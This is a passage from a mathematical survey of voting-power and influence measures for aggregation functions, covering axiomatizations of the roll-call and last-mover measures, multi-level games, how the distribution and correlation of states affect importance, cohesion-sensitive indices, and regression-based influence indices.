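3. After both amendments, director 2 has p₂ + p₃/2 − p₂ = p₃/2, and director 3 has p₂/2.
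4. If full marks from director 1 alone now become enough, directors 2 and 3 both become null. As outsiders they must lose the same amount, so p₂ = p₃.

The same argument works for any other pair, so all three importances are equal.

The last step requires at least three agents. With two agents, other measures also satisfy the axioms, such as one based on a roll call that puts agent 1 first with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. For f = x₁²x₂², which is symmetric in the two agents, this measure gives agent 1 an importance of 7/12 and agent 2 an importance of 5/12. Adding a symmetry axiom makes the measure unique for two agents as well.

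The next part of the proof extends the result to step functions. Cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at finitely many points, the same for all agents, divides the possible states into boxes. A step function is constant inside each box and takes the average of the adjacent values on a boundary between boxes. One can build any such rule by starting with an outcome of 0 everywhere except when all states are 1, then raising the outcome one box at a time, starting with the highest boxes so that the rule stays monotone.

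Raising the outcome in a box matters only where the box touches the edge of the set of possible states, because a coalition's range compares the outcomes when its members are at 0 and at 1. Each relevant face of the box changes one coalition's range, so the homogeneous increments sharing axiom determines the effect. Suppose there are three agents and one cut at 1/2, and the outcome rises from 0 to 1 in the box where agents 1 and 3 are above 1/2 and agent 2 is below it.

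| Face of the box | Effect on range | Volume | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₃ = 1 | {1,3} gains | 1/2 | +1/12 | −1/6 | +1/12 |
| x₁ = 1 | {1} gains | 1/4 | +1/12 | −1/24 | −1/24 |
| x₃ = 1 | {3} gains | 1/4 | −1/24 | −1/24 | +1/12 |
| x₂ = 0 | {2} loses | 1/4 | +1/24 | −1/12 | +1/24 |
| Total | | | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 |

Agent 2 loses range on the last face because the outcome when it chooses 0 has risen. The totals are the same as when {1,3} becomes a winning coalition in a yes-or-no vote. The axioms determine the starting importances and every later change, so they determine the importances for the finished rule. Since φ satisfies the axioms, these importances must be the values of φ.

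Discretizability extends the result from step functions to other rules. Suppose a sequence of step functions with ever finer cuts approximates a rule f, and the largest difference from f tends to zero. The axiom requires the importances under the step functions to converge to those under f. Every continuous rule has such a sequence, so the four axioms determine its importances.

Step functions cannot approximate some rules with jumps closely enough for the theorem to apply. If an agency pays a grant in full once the average score reaches 0.6, every grid has a box that contains averages on both sides of 0.6. A step function has only one value inside that box, so it is wrong by at least 1/2 somewhere in it. The theorem therefore does not determine the agents' importances under this rule. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of approximation is restrictive and mention that one could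 relax it by ignoring differences that do not affect φ.

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, because for each one there is a measure that violates only that axiom:

- **Efficiency:** doubling φ gives importances that sum to two.
- **Null property:** the average of φ and an equal division gives a null agent 1/(2n).
- **Homogeneous increments sharing:** applying φ to f² violates it, as shown above.
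- **Discretizability:** one can change φ for x₁x₂²x₃³ and every rule that a finite chain of increments connects to it.

The last example works because no finite chain connects x₁x₂²x₃³ to a step function. Its ranges vary continuously with the other agents' states, while each increment changes a range by a constant on a box. One can therefore assign it importances of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 instead of 35/144, 50/144 and 59/144, and add the same correction to φ for all connected rules. The first three axioms still hold, but step functions that approximate the rule have importances that converge to the original values. (The formula in the paper gives shares that sum to 1/2, so one has to double them.)

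### Average convexity

The second characterisation, which Kurz and colleagues published in 2020, uses the average game, the cooperative game in which each coalition T is worth its range C(f,T). Its new axiom, average convexity, applies to mixtures of average games. Let F be a measure of importance, and take rules f₁, ..., f_p and g₁, ..., g_q. Let a₁, ..., a_p and b₁, ..., b_q be non-negative weights, with each set summing to one. If

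a₁C(f₁,T) + ... + a_pC(f_p,T) = b₁C(g₁,T) + ... + b_qC(g_q,T)

for every coalition T, then the axiom requires that

a₁F(f₁) + ... + a_pF(f_p) = b₁F(g₁) + ... + b_qF(g_q).

φ is the only measure on all aggregation functions that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property and average convexity. Kurz and colleagues prove the same result for systems with any finite number of levels.

They justify the axiom by interpreting C(f,T) as average strength. If one system's average strengths are a mixture of the average strengths in other systems, its agents' importances should be the same mixture of the importances in those systems.

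The proof uses rules that work like unanimity games. For a group S, let f_S be 1 if every member of S chooses exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a coalition has a range of 1 if it contains all of S, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency, symmetry and the null property then give each of the s members of S an importance of 1/s.

Now return to the grant that requires scores of at least 0.4 and 0.8. Reviewer 1 can decide the outcome if reviewer 2's score is high enough, which has probability 0.2. Reviewer 2 can decide it with probability 0.6, and the two together have a range of 1. A mixture of 20% of f_{1}, 60% of f_{2} and 20% of f_{1,2} has the same coalition ranges. The importances must therefore be

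0.2 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1) + 0.2 · (1/2, 1/2) = (0.3, 0.7).

Average convexity thus determines the split that the classical axioms left open.

Other rules require negative coefficients, because the individual ranges sum to more than one. Under max(x₁, x₂²), for example, the agents' ranges are 2/3 and 1/2. The coefficients of f_{1}, f_{2} and f_{1,2} are then 2/3, 1/2 and −1/6. Moving the negative term to the other side and dividing by 7/6 gives two proper mixtures. A mixture of 6/7 of the original rule and 1/7 of f_{1,2} has the same coalition ranges as a mixture of 4/7 of f_{1} and 3/7 of f_{2}. Average convexity then gives

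6/7 · F + 1/7 · (1/2, 1/2) = (4/7, 3/7),

so F = (7/12, 5/12). The general proof uses the same steps, since suitable coefficients exist for any list of coalition ranges.

Average convexity is much stronger than the ordinary mixture property because it also applies to different rules with the same coalition ranges. For instance, it requires each agent to be as important under the minimum of all states as under the maximum. It also implies the transfer axiom, because the ranges under max(f,g) and min(f,g) have the same sum as the ranges under f and g.

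Unlike the 2019 theorem, this one covers two agents and rules with jumps, but it has to assume symmetry, which homogeneous increments sharing implies when there are at least three agents. Without symmetry, one could give a favoured agent 2/(n + 1) and every other agent 1/(n + 1) under the rule that requires everyone to choose 1, and extend this choice by average convexity. The other three axioms are also necessary. Doubling φ violates only efficiency, averaging it with an equal division violates only the null property, and some of the measures φ^α violate only average convexity.

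### Axioms for the last-mover measure

*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* also contains a conjecture about the last-mover measure ψ̃. The conjecture extends Dubey and Shapley's axioms for the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which replace efficiency with a condition on total power. In the extension, this condition requires the importances to add up to the sum of the average distances that individual agents can move the outcome.

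If this condition refers to the plain sum of the values, the conjecture fails for the same reason as before. The values of φ^α and φ both sum to one, so ψ̃ + φ^α − φ has the same total as ψ̃. This combination also satisfies symmetry, the null property and transfer. For x₁x₂² and α = 1/2, it gives 7/24 and 13/24, while ψ̃ gives 8/24 and 12/24.

More is known about systems with finitely many levels. Kurz and colleagues credit Josep Freixas with axiomatising, in 2005, a Penrose-Banzhaf index for several levels of both votes and outcomes. For votes with abstention, Freixas and Lucchetti (2014) axiomatise an index with two components in *Power in voting rules with abstention*, and Bernardi's doctoral thesis (2018) draws on a new axiomatisation of the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

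The Banzhaf index has several extensions to agents with multiple levels, and these can rank agents differently. Freixas and Pons (2021), in *An Appropriate Way to Extend the Banzhaf Index for Multiple Levels*, prove that the most recognised extension does not always preserve the desirability relation when agents have more than three levels. Agent i is at least as desirable as agent j if giving i the higher of any two levels and j the lower never produces a lower outcome than the reverse.

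The measure ψ̃ does preserve this relation. Write f(a,b) for the outcome when i is at a and j is at b, with the other agents' states fixed. Then ψ̃ᵢ − ψ̃ⱼ is the average over t and the other agents' states of

[f(1,t) − f(t,1)] + [f(t,0) − f(0,t)].

If i is at least as desirable as j, neither bracket can be negative. The same comparison works for the coalition ranges in the Shapley formula, so φ preserves the desirability relation too.

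For real-valued states, no characterisation of ψ̃ seems to have appeared since 2018. But the 2020 proof for φ can easily be adapted by replacing efficiency with the total-power condition. If S has two or more members, no agent can move the outcome alone under f_S, so the total power is zero, and symmetry and the null property give every agent zero. If S has one member, that agent gets 1. Average convexity extends these values to all rules, and the result is C(f,{i}), which is ψ̃ᵢ.

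This characterisation has the same weakness as Dubey and Shapley's, because its total-power condition already refers to ψ̃. It also does not cover the normalised measure ψ, which violates transfer and therefore average convexity.

### How much the new axioms assume

One can object that the axioms for φ, especially average convexity, come close to writing down its formula. Average convexity makes importance depend only on the coalition ranges and requires mixtures of ranges to produce mixtures of importances. The rest is essentially Shapley's 1953 theorem applied to the average game. Someone who doubts that coalition ranges contain everything relevant has no reason to accept average convexity.

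Homogeneous increments sharing also refers to coalition ranges, and Kurz and colleagues concede that it is "a quite strong axiom". They defend it by pointing to symmetric gain-loss, a similar axiom for yes-or-no votes that Laruelle and Valenciano used in 2001. Symmetric gain-loss requires that when one more coalition becomes winning, its members all gain the same amount and the outsiders all lose the same amount. This axiom is also strong, since it implies the transfer axiom.

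The precedent is only a partial defence, because symmetric gain-loss allows the gains and losses to depend on the rest of the voting rule, while homogeneous increments sharing does not. Kurz and colleagues also admit that their axiom has much more far-reaching consequences, since raising the outcome in even a single box can change the ranges of several coalitions.

The axiom in the 2019 theorem leaves the constants open and allows them to differ between coalitions of the same size. With at least three agents, the proof derives both the equal treatment of agents and the Shapley weights rather than assuming them. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore accept giving every speaking order the same probability.

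The uniform distribution of states, by contrast, is already part of the axioms. Homogeneous increments sharing uses the volume of a box, which is its probability under the uniform distribution, and average convexity uses ranges averaged over that distribution. If one calculates the ranges with another symmetric density, the 2020 proof works without further changes and singles out the roll-call measure for that density. A critic who believes that the suppliers' states follow the density 6x(1 − x) can therefore defend an importance of 2/5 for supplier 1 with the same kind of axioms that lead to 5/12.

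## Choosing the levels and the distribution of states

The axioms determine φ uniquely only after the user has decided whether the agents' states form a continuous scale or come in a few levels, such as grades, and how likely the different states are. Both choices can change the importances considerably.

### States that come in levels

A voter who may abstain has three options, and a teacher who grades from A to F has five. Josep Freixas and William Zwicker introduced the (j,k) simple game in 2003 to model such systems. Each agent chooses one of j ordered levels, numbered 0 to j − 1, and the outcome is one of k ordered levels, numbered 0 to k − 1. As with aggregation functions, the outcome never falls when an agent moves up a level. It is 0 if everyone chooses the lowest level and k − 1 if everyone chooses the highest. A yes-or-no vote is a (2,2) simple game, and allowing abstention makes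 it a (3,2) simple game.

Schools provide many other examples. Freixas and Zwicker (2009), in *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval*, mention pass-fail grading, where the outcome has two levels but the inputs have more. Kurz (2016), in *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index*, describes how Bavarian pupils qualify for the Gymnasium, the most academic type of secondary school. Their grades in three subjects run from 1 (the best) to 6, and they need no entrance test if the three grades add up to at most 7. With the grades in reverse order, this is a (6,2) simple game.

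Freixas defined an index for these systems in *The Shapley–Shubik power index for games with several levels of approval*. In a roll call, the agents announce their levels in a random order, and every level is equally likely. For each h from 1 to k − 1, the h-pivot is the agent whose announcement determines whether the outcome will be at least h. Every roll call therefore has k − 1 pivots, and an agent's index is its average share of these pivots.

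The three-level system by Kurz and colleagues mentioned earlier is a (3,3) simple game with two agents. The outcome is 2 if either agent chooses 2, and otherwise it equals agent 2's choice. Suppose agent 2 speaks first and chooses 1. The outcome can then only be 1 or 2, so agent 2 is the 1-pivot. Agent 1's choice decides between 1 and 2, so agent 1 is the 2-pivot. The pivots depend only on which agent speaks first and what that agent chooses, so there are six equally likely cases.

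| First speaker | Its choice | Pivots for agent 1 | Pivots for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 gets 5 of the 12 pivots and agent 2 gets 7, so the index is (5/12, 7/12).

The coalition ranges of this system, C(v,{1}) = 1/2 and C(v,{2}) = 2/3, give the same result. For agent 1, the Shapley formula gives

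1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 2/3) = 5/12.

The input levels only need an order, but the output levels need numerical values. The calculation above puts the middle outcome halfway between the other two. If the middle outcome has value m on a scale from 0 to 1, agent 1's index is (3 − m)/6. If the middle outcome is almost as good as the best one, say m = 0.8, the index is about 0.37 instead of 0.42.

Kurz uses a slightly different index, which counts the outcomes that are still possible instead of measuring the distance between the highest and the lowest. The two versions differ when there are gaps between the possible outcomes. If agent 2 chooses 0 in the example, agent 1 can produce an outcome of 0 or 2 but not 1, so agent 2 has already excluded one outcome. Counting outcomes gives (1/3, 2/3). The two versions agree for continuous aggregation functions, because every value between the lowest and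 highest possible outcomes can occur.

### From levels to a continuous scale

One can turn any (j,k) simple game into an aggregation function without changing the importances. Each level corresponds to one of j equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1. In the example, a state below 1/3 counts as level 0, a state between 1/3 and 2/3 as level 1, and a state above 2/3 as level 2. The outcome is the level the game assigns, divided by k − 1. On the border between two or more boxes of states, the outcome is the average of the outcomes in those boxes.

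Kurz and colleagues prove that φ for this step function equals the index for levels. Each combination of levels has probability 1/jⁿ, which is also the volume of its box. The states 0 and 1 lie in the lowest and highest parts of the scale, so an agent that moves from 0 to 1 moves from the lowest level to the highest. Each coalition therefore has the same range in both systems, which makes the last-mover measure the same too.

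The step function can also handle levels that are not equally likely by dividing the scale into unequal parts. If 10% of voters abstain and the rest divide evenly, the parts are 0 to 0.45, 0.45 to 0.55, and 0.55 to 1.

The index for levels approaches φ as the levels become finer. An example is the two-supplier machine, f = x₁x₂², with each state taking one of j evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

| Number of levels | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | Continuous |
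|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of supplier 1 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.425 | 0.421 | 0.417 |

With eleven levels, the continuous measure is already accurate to within 0.01. It is often easier to calculate, so it is a reasonable substitute when the rule changes gradually.

The number of levels matters more for rules that depend on the ends of the scale. Kurz and colleagues consider a rule that requires agent 1 to choose any level above the lowest and agent 2 to choose the highest. With j levels, the index is 1/j for agent 1 and (j − 1)/j for agent 2. The agents are equally important with two levels, but with ten levels the values are 0.1 and 0.9. If a rating form has ten boxes and reviewers tick only three of them, treating all ten as equally likely can give misleading results.

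### Why the distribution matters

In a yes-or-no vote, the roll-call result is the same for every exchangeable distribution of votes. With three or more levels it is not. Suppose the outcome is 1 if x₁ is at least 0.3 and x₂ is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. If the states are uniform, agents 1 and 2 can decide the outcome with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the Shapley formula gives φ = (0.3, 0.7). (Ten equally likely levels, with thresholds at levels 3 and 7, give the same values.)

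Now suppose the states practically always lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Agent 1 then meets its threshold and agent 2 misses its own. Agent 2's announcement alone settles the outcome, so φ = (0, 1). This assumes that more extreme states remain possible, however unlikely. If no agent could ever leave the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the outcome would always be 0 and neither agent would matter.

For any distribution that both agents share, the result depends only on the probability m that a state falls between the two thresholds:

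φ = ((1 − m)/2, (1 + m)/2).

The value of m is 0.4 when the states are uniformly distributed. If all states are close to 0 or 1, m is 0 and the agents are equally important, as in a yes-or-no vote where both must agree. Agent 1's importance can therefore range from 0 to 1/2, but it can never exceed agent 2's, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. More generally, if one agent is at least as desirable as another, its φ and ψ̃ are at least as large as the other's under every exchangeable distribution.

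For some rules, φ hardly depends on the distribution of states. In a weighted sum, each agent's importance is its weight under any distribution, even if the states are correlated. For the Choquet and multilinear extensions of a yes-or-no rule, φ is the Shapley-Shubik index under any exchangeable distribution. This holds for the Choquet extension because exchangeable states produce exchangeable votes at every level t, so the yes-or-no result applies at each level. A committee that uses a weighted median can therefore calculate φ without knowing which tax rates its members tend to propose, as long as the members do not differ systematically.

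The last-mover measure is more sensitive. With three equal members and a median rule, ψ̃ is the average distance between the other two members' proposals. If the proposals are independent and uniform between 10% and 50%, this is about 13 percentage points. If members usually propose rates within 2 points of each other, a member can usually move the outcome by at most 2 points, although φ is still 1/3.

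### How often agents abstain

Abstention is a practical case in which someone has to choose the probabilities. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* analyzes a vote among three agents in which a motion passes if agent 1 votes yes and agents 2 and 3 do not both vote no. Without abstention, this is the directors' game [3; 2,1,1]. If agents can abstain, an abstention counts as a no from agent 1 and as a yes from agent 2 or 3.

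If an agent abstains with probability a and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability, then φ₁ = 1 − (1 − a)(2 − a)/6.

| Probability of abstaining | φ₁ | φ₂ = φ₃ | ψ̃₁ | ψ̃₂ = ψ̃₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The index for levels corresponds to the row for 1/3, where the exact values of φ are 22/27, 5/54 and 5/54. The balance between yes and no now matters too. When a third of the votes are abstentions, φ₁ is 21/27 if all the others are yes and 23/27 if they are all no.

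Giving yes and no equal probabilities is natural because any proposal can be restated as its opposite, which swaps the yes and no votes. But abstentions stay abstentions, so this symmetry is no reason to set their probability at one third. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* notes that abstention is rare in some legislatures and much more common in others.

Friedman and Parker (2018), in *The conditional Shapley–Shubik measure for ternary voting games*, define an agent's power as the probability that it is the pivot, given that it does not abstain. In the roll call above, with all three options equally likely, agent 1 is the pivot with probability 14/27 if it votes yes and 26/27 if it votes no or abstains. Excluding its abstentions lowers its value from 22/27 to 20/27. The other two agents' values stay at 5/54 each, so the total falls from 1 to 25/27.

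The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what a vote is worth to an agent that casts one. It is less suitable if an agent can block a motion by abstaining, as agent 1 can.

### Uniform or estimated states

The main argument for uniform states is that they leave out the agents' behaviour, so the index measures only the rule. People who design constitutions usually want this, because the rule will outlast the current members and their opinions. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* refers to a veil of ignorance, behind which nobody knows how the agents will vote. Uniform states also let us compare two rules on equal terms and avoid disputes about whose data to use.

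Ignorance does not always lead to one particular distribution, however. In the machine with f = x₁x₂², supplier 2's state x₂ is the probability that a given one of its two parts works. We could equally describe supplier 2 by the probability y = x₂² that both parts work, which makes the rule f = x₁y. If y is uniform instead of x₂, each supplier has importance 1/2, rather than 5/12 for supplier 1 and 7/12 for supplier 2. The machine is the same, and someone who knows nothing about the parts has no reason to prefer either description, so assuming a uniform distribution is only meaningful when there is a good reason to use a particular scale.

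Estimated distributions are better for questions about how a system works in practice. Suppose a machine needs ten independent parts, each supplied by a different company. With uniform states, a supplier can change the machine's chance of running by only 1/512 on average. Real parts are much more reliable. If each works with probability 0.99 on average, a supplier can change this chance by 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91. An engineer who relied on the uniform calculation would conclude that no single part matters much, even though almost any failure stops the machine.

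The estimates can differ between agents. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* defines versions of both measures in which each agent has its own density. The values of φ still sum to one, but equivalent agents no longer have to be equally important. Suppose a machine needs one part from each of two suppliers, so f = x₁x₂, and the parts work with average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

| | Uniform states: φ | Uniform states: ψ̃ | Estimated states: φ | Estimated states: ψ̃ |
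|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 (average 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Supplier 2 (average 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Supplier 2, the less reliable one, is more important under the estimated distribution. This suits an engineer deciding which supplier to inspect, because supplier 2's state is more informative about whether the machine will run. The uniform values are better for dividing a bonus, because the estimated distribution would give supplier 1 less for making better parts.

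If it is unclear which distribution is right, one can calculate the importances under several and see which conclusions survive.

### Correlated states

Agents' states are often correlated. For example, weather forecasts rely on the same measurements, and members of one party make similar proposals. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* acknowledges that independence is clearly violated in several practical contexts but covers only cases where it holds.

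The definitions still apply when the agents' states are correlated, because one can average the coalition ranges over the joint distribution of the states. With two agents, correlation makes no difference, because each agent's range depends only on the other's state. With more agents, the first difficulty is getting enough data to estimate the joint distribution. Five reviewers who each choose among six grades can produce 7,776 combinations. Describing their behaviour takes 25 probabilities if the reviewers are independent, but 7,775 without any assumptions.

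A second difficulty is that the range of possible outcomes does not reflect what one announcement reveals about the next. Suppose two forecasts always agree and the outcome is their average. Knowing the first forecast is then enough to know the outcome. But the range still allows for every possible value of the second forecast, so φ gives each forecast an importance of 1/2. A grid operator who used φ to decide whether the second forecast is worth buying would get the wrong answer.

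The same problem affects the tax committee. Suppose members 1 and 2 always propose the same rate, member 3's proposal is independent of theirs, and each proposal is uniformly distributed. The median is then always the rate that members 1 and 2 propose.

| | Members 1 and 2, each | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|
| φ with independent states | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| φ with members 1 and 2 in agreement | 7/18 | 4/18 |
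| ψ̃ with members 1 and 2 in agreement | 1/3 | 0 |

Member 3 can never change the outcome by speaking last, so ψ̃₃ is 0. But φ₃ is 4/18, because member 3 narrows the range when it speaks between the other two, even though everyone could already predict the result. If two agents always act together, it is better to treat them as a single agent. Here that agent would be a dictator, and member 3 would be a null agent.

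Correlation can also be weaker and affect all agents alike. Under Philip Straffin's homogeneity assumption, all agents vote yes with the same probability p, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent's probability of being able to change a yes-or-no result then equals its Shapley-Shubik index, by Owen's diagonal formula. *Voting Power* (2012) points out that this equality no longer holds once even a few agents can abstain. For instance, if all agents in the three-agent vote with abstention share the same probabilities of yes, abstention and no, and every combination of these probabilities is equally likely, agent 1 can change the result with probability 5/6, while its index for levels is 22/27.

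### Coalitions that are unlikely to form

In parliaments, some parties also refuse to work together. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, account for this in yes-or-no votes by giving each coalition S a cohesion score κ(S). In the standard formulas, each coalition S that agent i might join has a fixed probability. Pitz and Ferraz multiply this probability by κ(S ∪ {i})ᵇ, then rescale so that the probabilities for agent i sum to one. The exponent b determines how strongly cohesion counts, and b = 0 gives the classical index.

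Pitz and Ferraz's simplest example is the German parliament elected in 1980. The conservative CDU/CSU had 226 seats, the social democratic SPD 218 and the liberal FDP 53. Any two of the three had a majority, so each party has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. Pitz and Ferraz place the parties on a left-right scale at 7, 3 and 5.5 and set the cohesion of a coalition to 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between its outermost members, so a single party has a cohesion of 1.

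The FDP has a swing when it joins either of the other parties. With b = 1, these two coalitions contribute 0.40/6 + 0.29/6 ≈ 0.114, out of a total of 0.514 for all the coalitions the FDP could join. Its value is therefore 0.114/0.514 ≈ 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the CDU/CSU and 0.17 for the SPD. These values sum to 0.59 rather than 1, so Pitz and Ferraz divide each one by their sum.

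| | Seats | Shapley-Shubik | With the FDP at 5.5 | With the FDP at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 226 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.387 |
| SPD | 218 | 0.333 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| FDP | 53 | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.394 |

The last column represents the FDP's move towards the conservatives in 1982, when it left its coalition with the SPD and a new government took office. The SPD drops 6.7 percentage points, although it keeps all its seats.

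The effect is larger when a party is excluded altogether. In the parliament elected in 2025, the far-right AfD has 152 of 630 seats and a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.233, which is also the SPD's index. If all coalitions between the AfD and other parties have a cohesion of 0, the AfD's index falls to 0, while the SPD's rises to 0.319 and the CDU/CSU's rises from 0.400 to 0.545.

These indices have weaknesses that the roll-call measure avoids. In a roll call, the agents' values sum to one under any distribution of votes. The cohesion values do not, because each agent has its own set of coalition probabilities, and these need not come from a single random process. Dividing by the total makes the values sum to one, but they are then no longer additive, as with the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index. The division is also impossible when no feasible coalition has a majority, because the total is then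 zero. In the French National Assembly elected in 2024, Pitz and Ferraz find that every index is zero if both the far-right RN and the left-wing alliance NFP are excluded.

The results also depend on who counts as an agent. If one splits the NFP into a radical and a moderate part and excludes only the radical part and the RN, the remaining parties have a comfortable majority, and the moderate left becomes the most powerful group, with an index of 0.384. The model takes the cohesion values as given, but Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that in reality these values result from the parties' own strategies, so a party may be able to change its measured power by changing its declared position.

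## What the two measures leave out, and other measures of influence

Even a careful estimate of the states' probabilities affects only part of the calculation. In a coalition range C(f,T), the agents outside T have random states, but the agents in T are all at 1 or all at 0. Both φ and ψ̃ are calculated from coalition ranges, so neither uses the rule's interior values, which are the outcomes when every agent's state lies strictly between 0 and 1.

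Kurz and colleagues discovered this while proving their 2019 theorem. They call the interior values "more or less irrelevant" for φ, concede that one might criticise this, and leave open what it means. In their example, three agents each choose one of four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and the outcome also has four levels. Changing the outcome for the choices 1, 2 and 1 to any other level does not directly change any agent's importance. It can have an effect only indirectly, if monotonicity forces other outcomes to change too.

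This matters more as the scale gets finer. A yes-or-no vote has no interior combinations. With three agents and four levels, 8 of the 64 combinations are interior, and with ten levels, 512 of the 1,000 are. On a continuous scale, a randomly drawn combination is interior with probability one.

### An override at the ends of the scale

Suppose an operator chooses how far to open a valve, from x = 0 (closed) to x = 1 (fully open). A safety system sends a signal y, also between 0 and 1. The valve's actual opening is

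f(x,y) = x + r(y), cut off at 0 and 1.

The correction r(y) rises linearly from −1 to 0 as y goes from 0 to a small number ε. It stays at 0 until y reaches 1 − ε, then rises linearly to 1 as y goes to 1. This rule is a continuous aggregation function. With ε = 0.01, the operator alone sets the opening for 98% of the possible signals, but a signal of exactly 0 closes the valve and a signal of exactly 1 opens it fully, whatever the operator wants.

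When the signal is in the middle, the operator can move the outcome by 1. When it is within ε of either end, the operator can move the outcome by 1/2 on average. The safety system can always move the valve from closed to fully open. Therefore

ψ̃₁ = (1 − 2ε) · 1 + 2ε · 1/2 = 1 − ε and ψ̃₂ = 1.

The Shapley formula then gives

φ₁ = 1/2 · (1 − ε) + 1/2 · (1 − 1) = (1 − ε)/2 and φ₂ = (1 + ε)/2.

With ε = 0.01, φ is (0.495, 0.505), and both measures rank the safety system slightly above the operator. As ε approaches zero, φ approaches (1/2, 1/2) and ψ̃ approaches (1, 1), although the probability that the signal has any effect approaches zero.

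The roll call shows why. If the operator goes first and announces 0.4, the opening will almost certainly be 0.4. But every opening from 0 to 1 is still possible, so the operator's cut is zero. The safety system announces its signal next and gets credit for the whole cut, even if that signal is 0.5 and changes nothing.

The result also depends heavily on where the scale ends. If the signal could only range from ε to 1 − ε, the safety system would be a null agent, so removing 1% of the scale at each end lowers its φ from 0.505 to 0. One should therefore check that the agents could choose the states at the ends of their scales before using either measure.

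The last-mover measure ψ̃ can overstate an agent's usual effect but cannot understate it, because under a monotone rule a move between two interior states never changes the outcome by more than a move from 0 to 1. The roll-call measure can err in either direction, since its values must sum to one. Here it gives the operator only about half of the total.

### What an agent could do

Both measures can be defended as describing what agents could do rather than what they usually do. In *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2014), Marichal and Mathonet define the influence of a coalition as the gap between the highest and lowest outcomes it can produce, averaged over the choices of everyone else. Under a monotone rule, the extreme states produce these outcomes, so using those states follows from looking for the largest possible change and is not an arbitrary choice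 of test points.

For some purposes this is the right thing to look for. An attacker who takes over the safety system will send a signal that closes the valve or opens it fully, rather than a random one. The plant's owner should therefore protect the safety system at least as well as the operator's controls. Similarly, a veto can be important even if its holder rarely uses it.

This defence is more convincing for ψ̃ than for φ. The roll-call measure is supposed to show how much an agent's announcement narrows down the outcome, but it covers only the range of possible outcomes, not how likely they are. Someone predicting the valve's opening should ask the operator and can almost ignore the safety signal. A measure has to use the interior values to capture this difference.

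### The best linear approximation

One measure that uses the interior values is Marichal and Mathonet's index, the coefficient of xᵢ in the linear function closest to f. Its formula is

Iᵢ(f) = 12 · ∫ f(x) · (xᵢ − 1/2) dx,

where the integral runs over all agents' states. "Closest" means that the average squared difference from f is as small as possible. The integral is the covariance between the outcome and agent i's state. Multiplying it by 12 is the same as dividing it by 1/12, the variance of a uniformly distributed state, so the index is the slope of an ordinary regression line.

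This index compares the outcomes for two states of agent i, drawn at random, with everyone else's state fixed. It is the average difference between the two outcomes, higher state minus lower, divided by the average distance between the two states, which is 1/3. The last-mover measure ψ̃ uses the states 0 and 1 instead of two random ones.

If f is smooth, both measures also average the rate at which the outcome rises with the agent's state. The last-mover measure weights every part of the scale equally. Marichal and Mathonet's index uses the weight 6xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is 1.5 in the middle of the scale and falls to 0 at the ends.

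In the valve example, this weight almost removes the safety system's influence. For a signal y below ε, the average opening rises at the rate y/ε², and the upper end of the scale is a mirror image of the lower one. Therefore

I₂ = 2 · ∫₀^ε 6y(1 − y) · (y/ε²) dy = 4ε − 3ε².

The operator's index is I₁ = 1 − ε. As ε approaches zero, this index approaches 1 and the other approaches 0, which matches who usually sets the valve.

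The index can also differ between rules that have the same ψ̃. With three agents, ψ̃ is 1/3 for each agent under both the median and the minimum, but Marichal and Mathonet's index is 0.4 under the median and 0.3 under the minimum. An agent changes the median only while its state lies between the other two, which happens mostly in the middle of the scale. It changes the minimum only while its state is below both of the others, which happens mostly near the lower end.

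The indices need not sum to one, as these figures show. Marichal and Mathonet compare rules using the correlation between an agent's state and the outcome. For three agents, this correlation is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 under the arithmetic mean and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 under the minimum. They conclude that each agent matters more under the mean.

If a rule treats all agents alike, every measure so far gives them equal importance, but the high states may still matter more or less than the low ones. *Measuring the Influence of the kth Largest Variable on Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) measures this difference by approximating f with a weighted sum of the sorted states instead of the agents' own states. If a machine needs one part from each of two suppliers, so that f = x₁x₂, the lower state has an influence of 0.8 and the higher state 0.2. An engineer who can improve only one part should therefore usually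 start with the less reliable one.

### Shares of the variance

Engineers who run computer models with uncertain inputs often measure an input's importance by its share of the variance of the output. This field is called global sensitivity analysis, and its classical measures are the Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Let Y = f(x) be the outcome. The first-order index of agent i is

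Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

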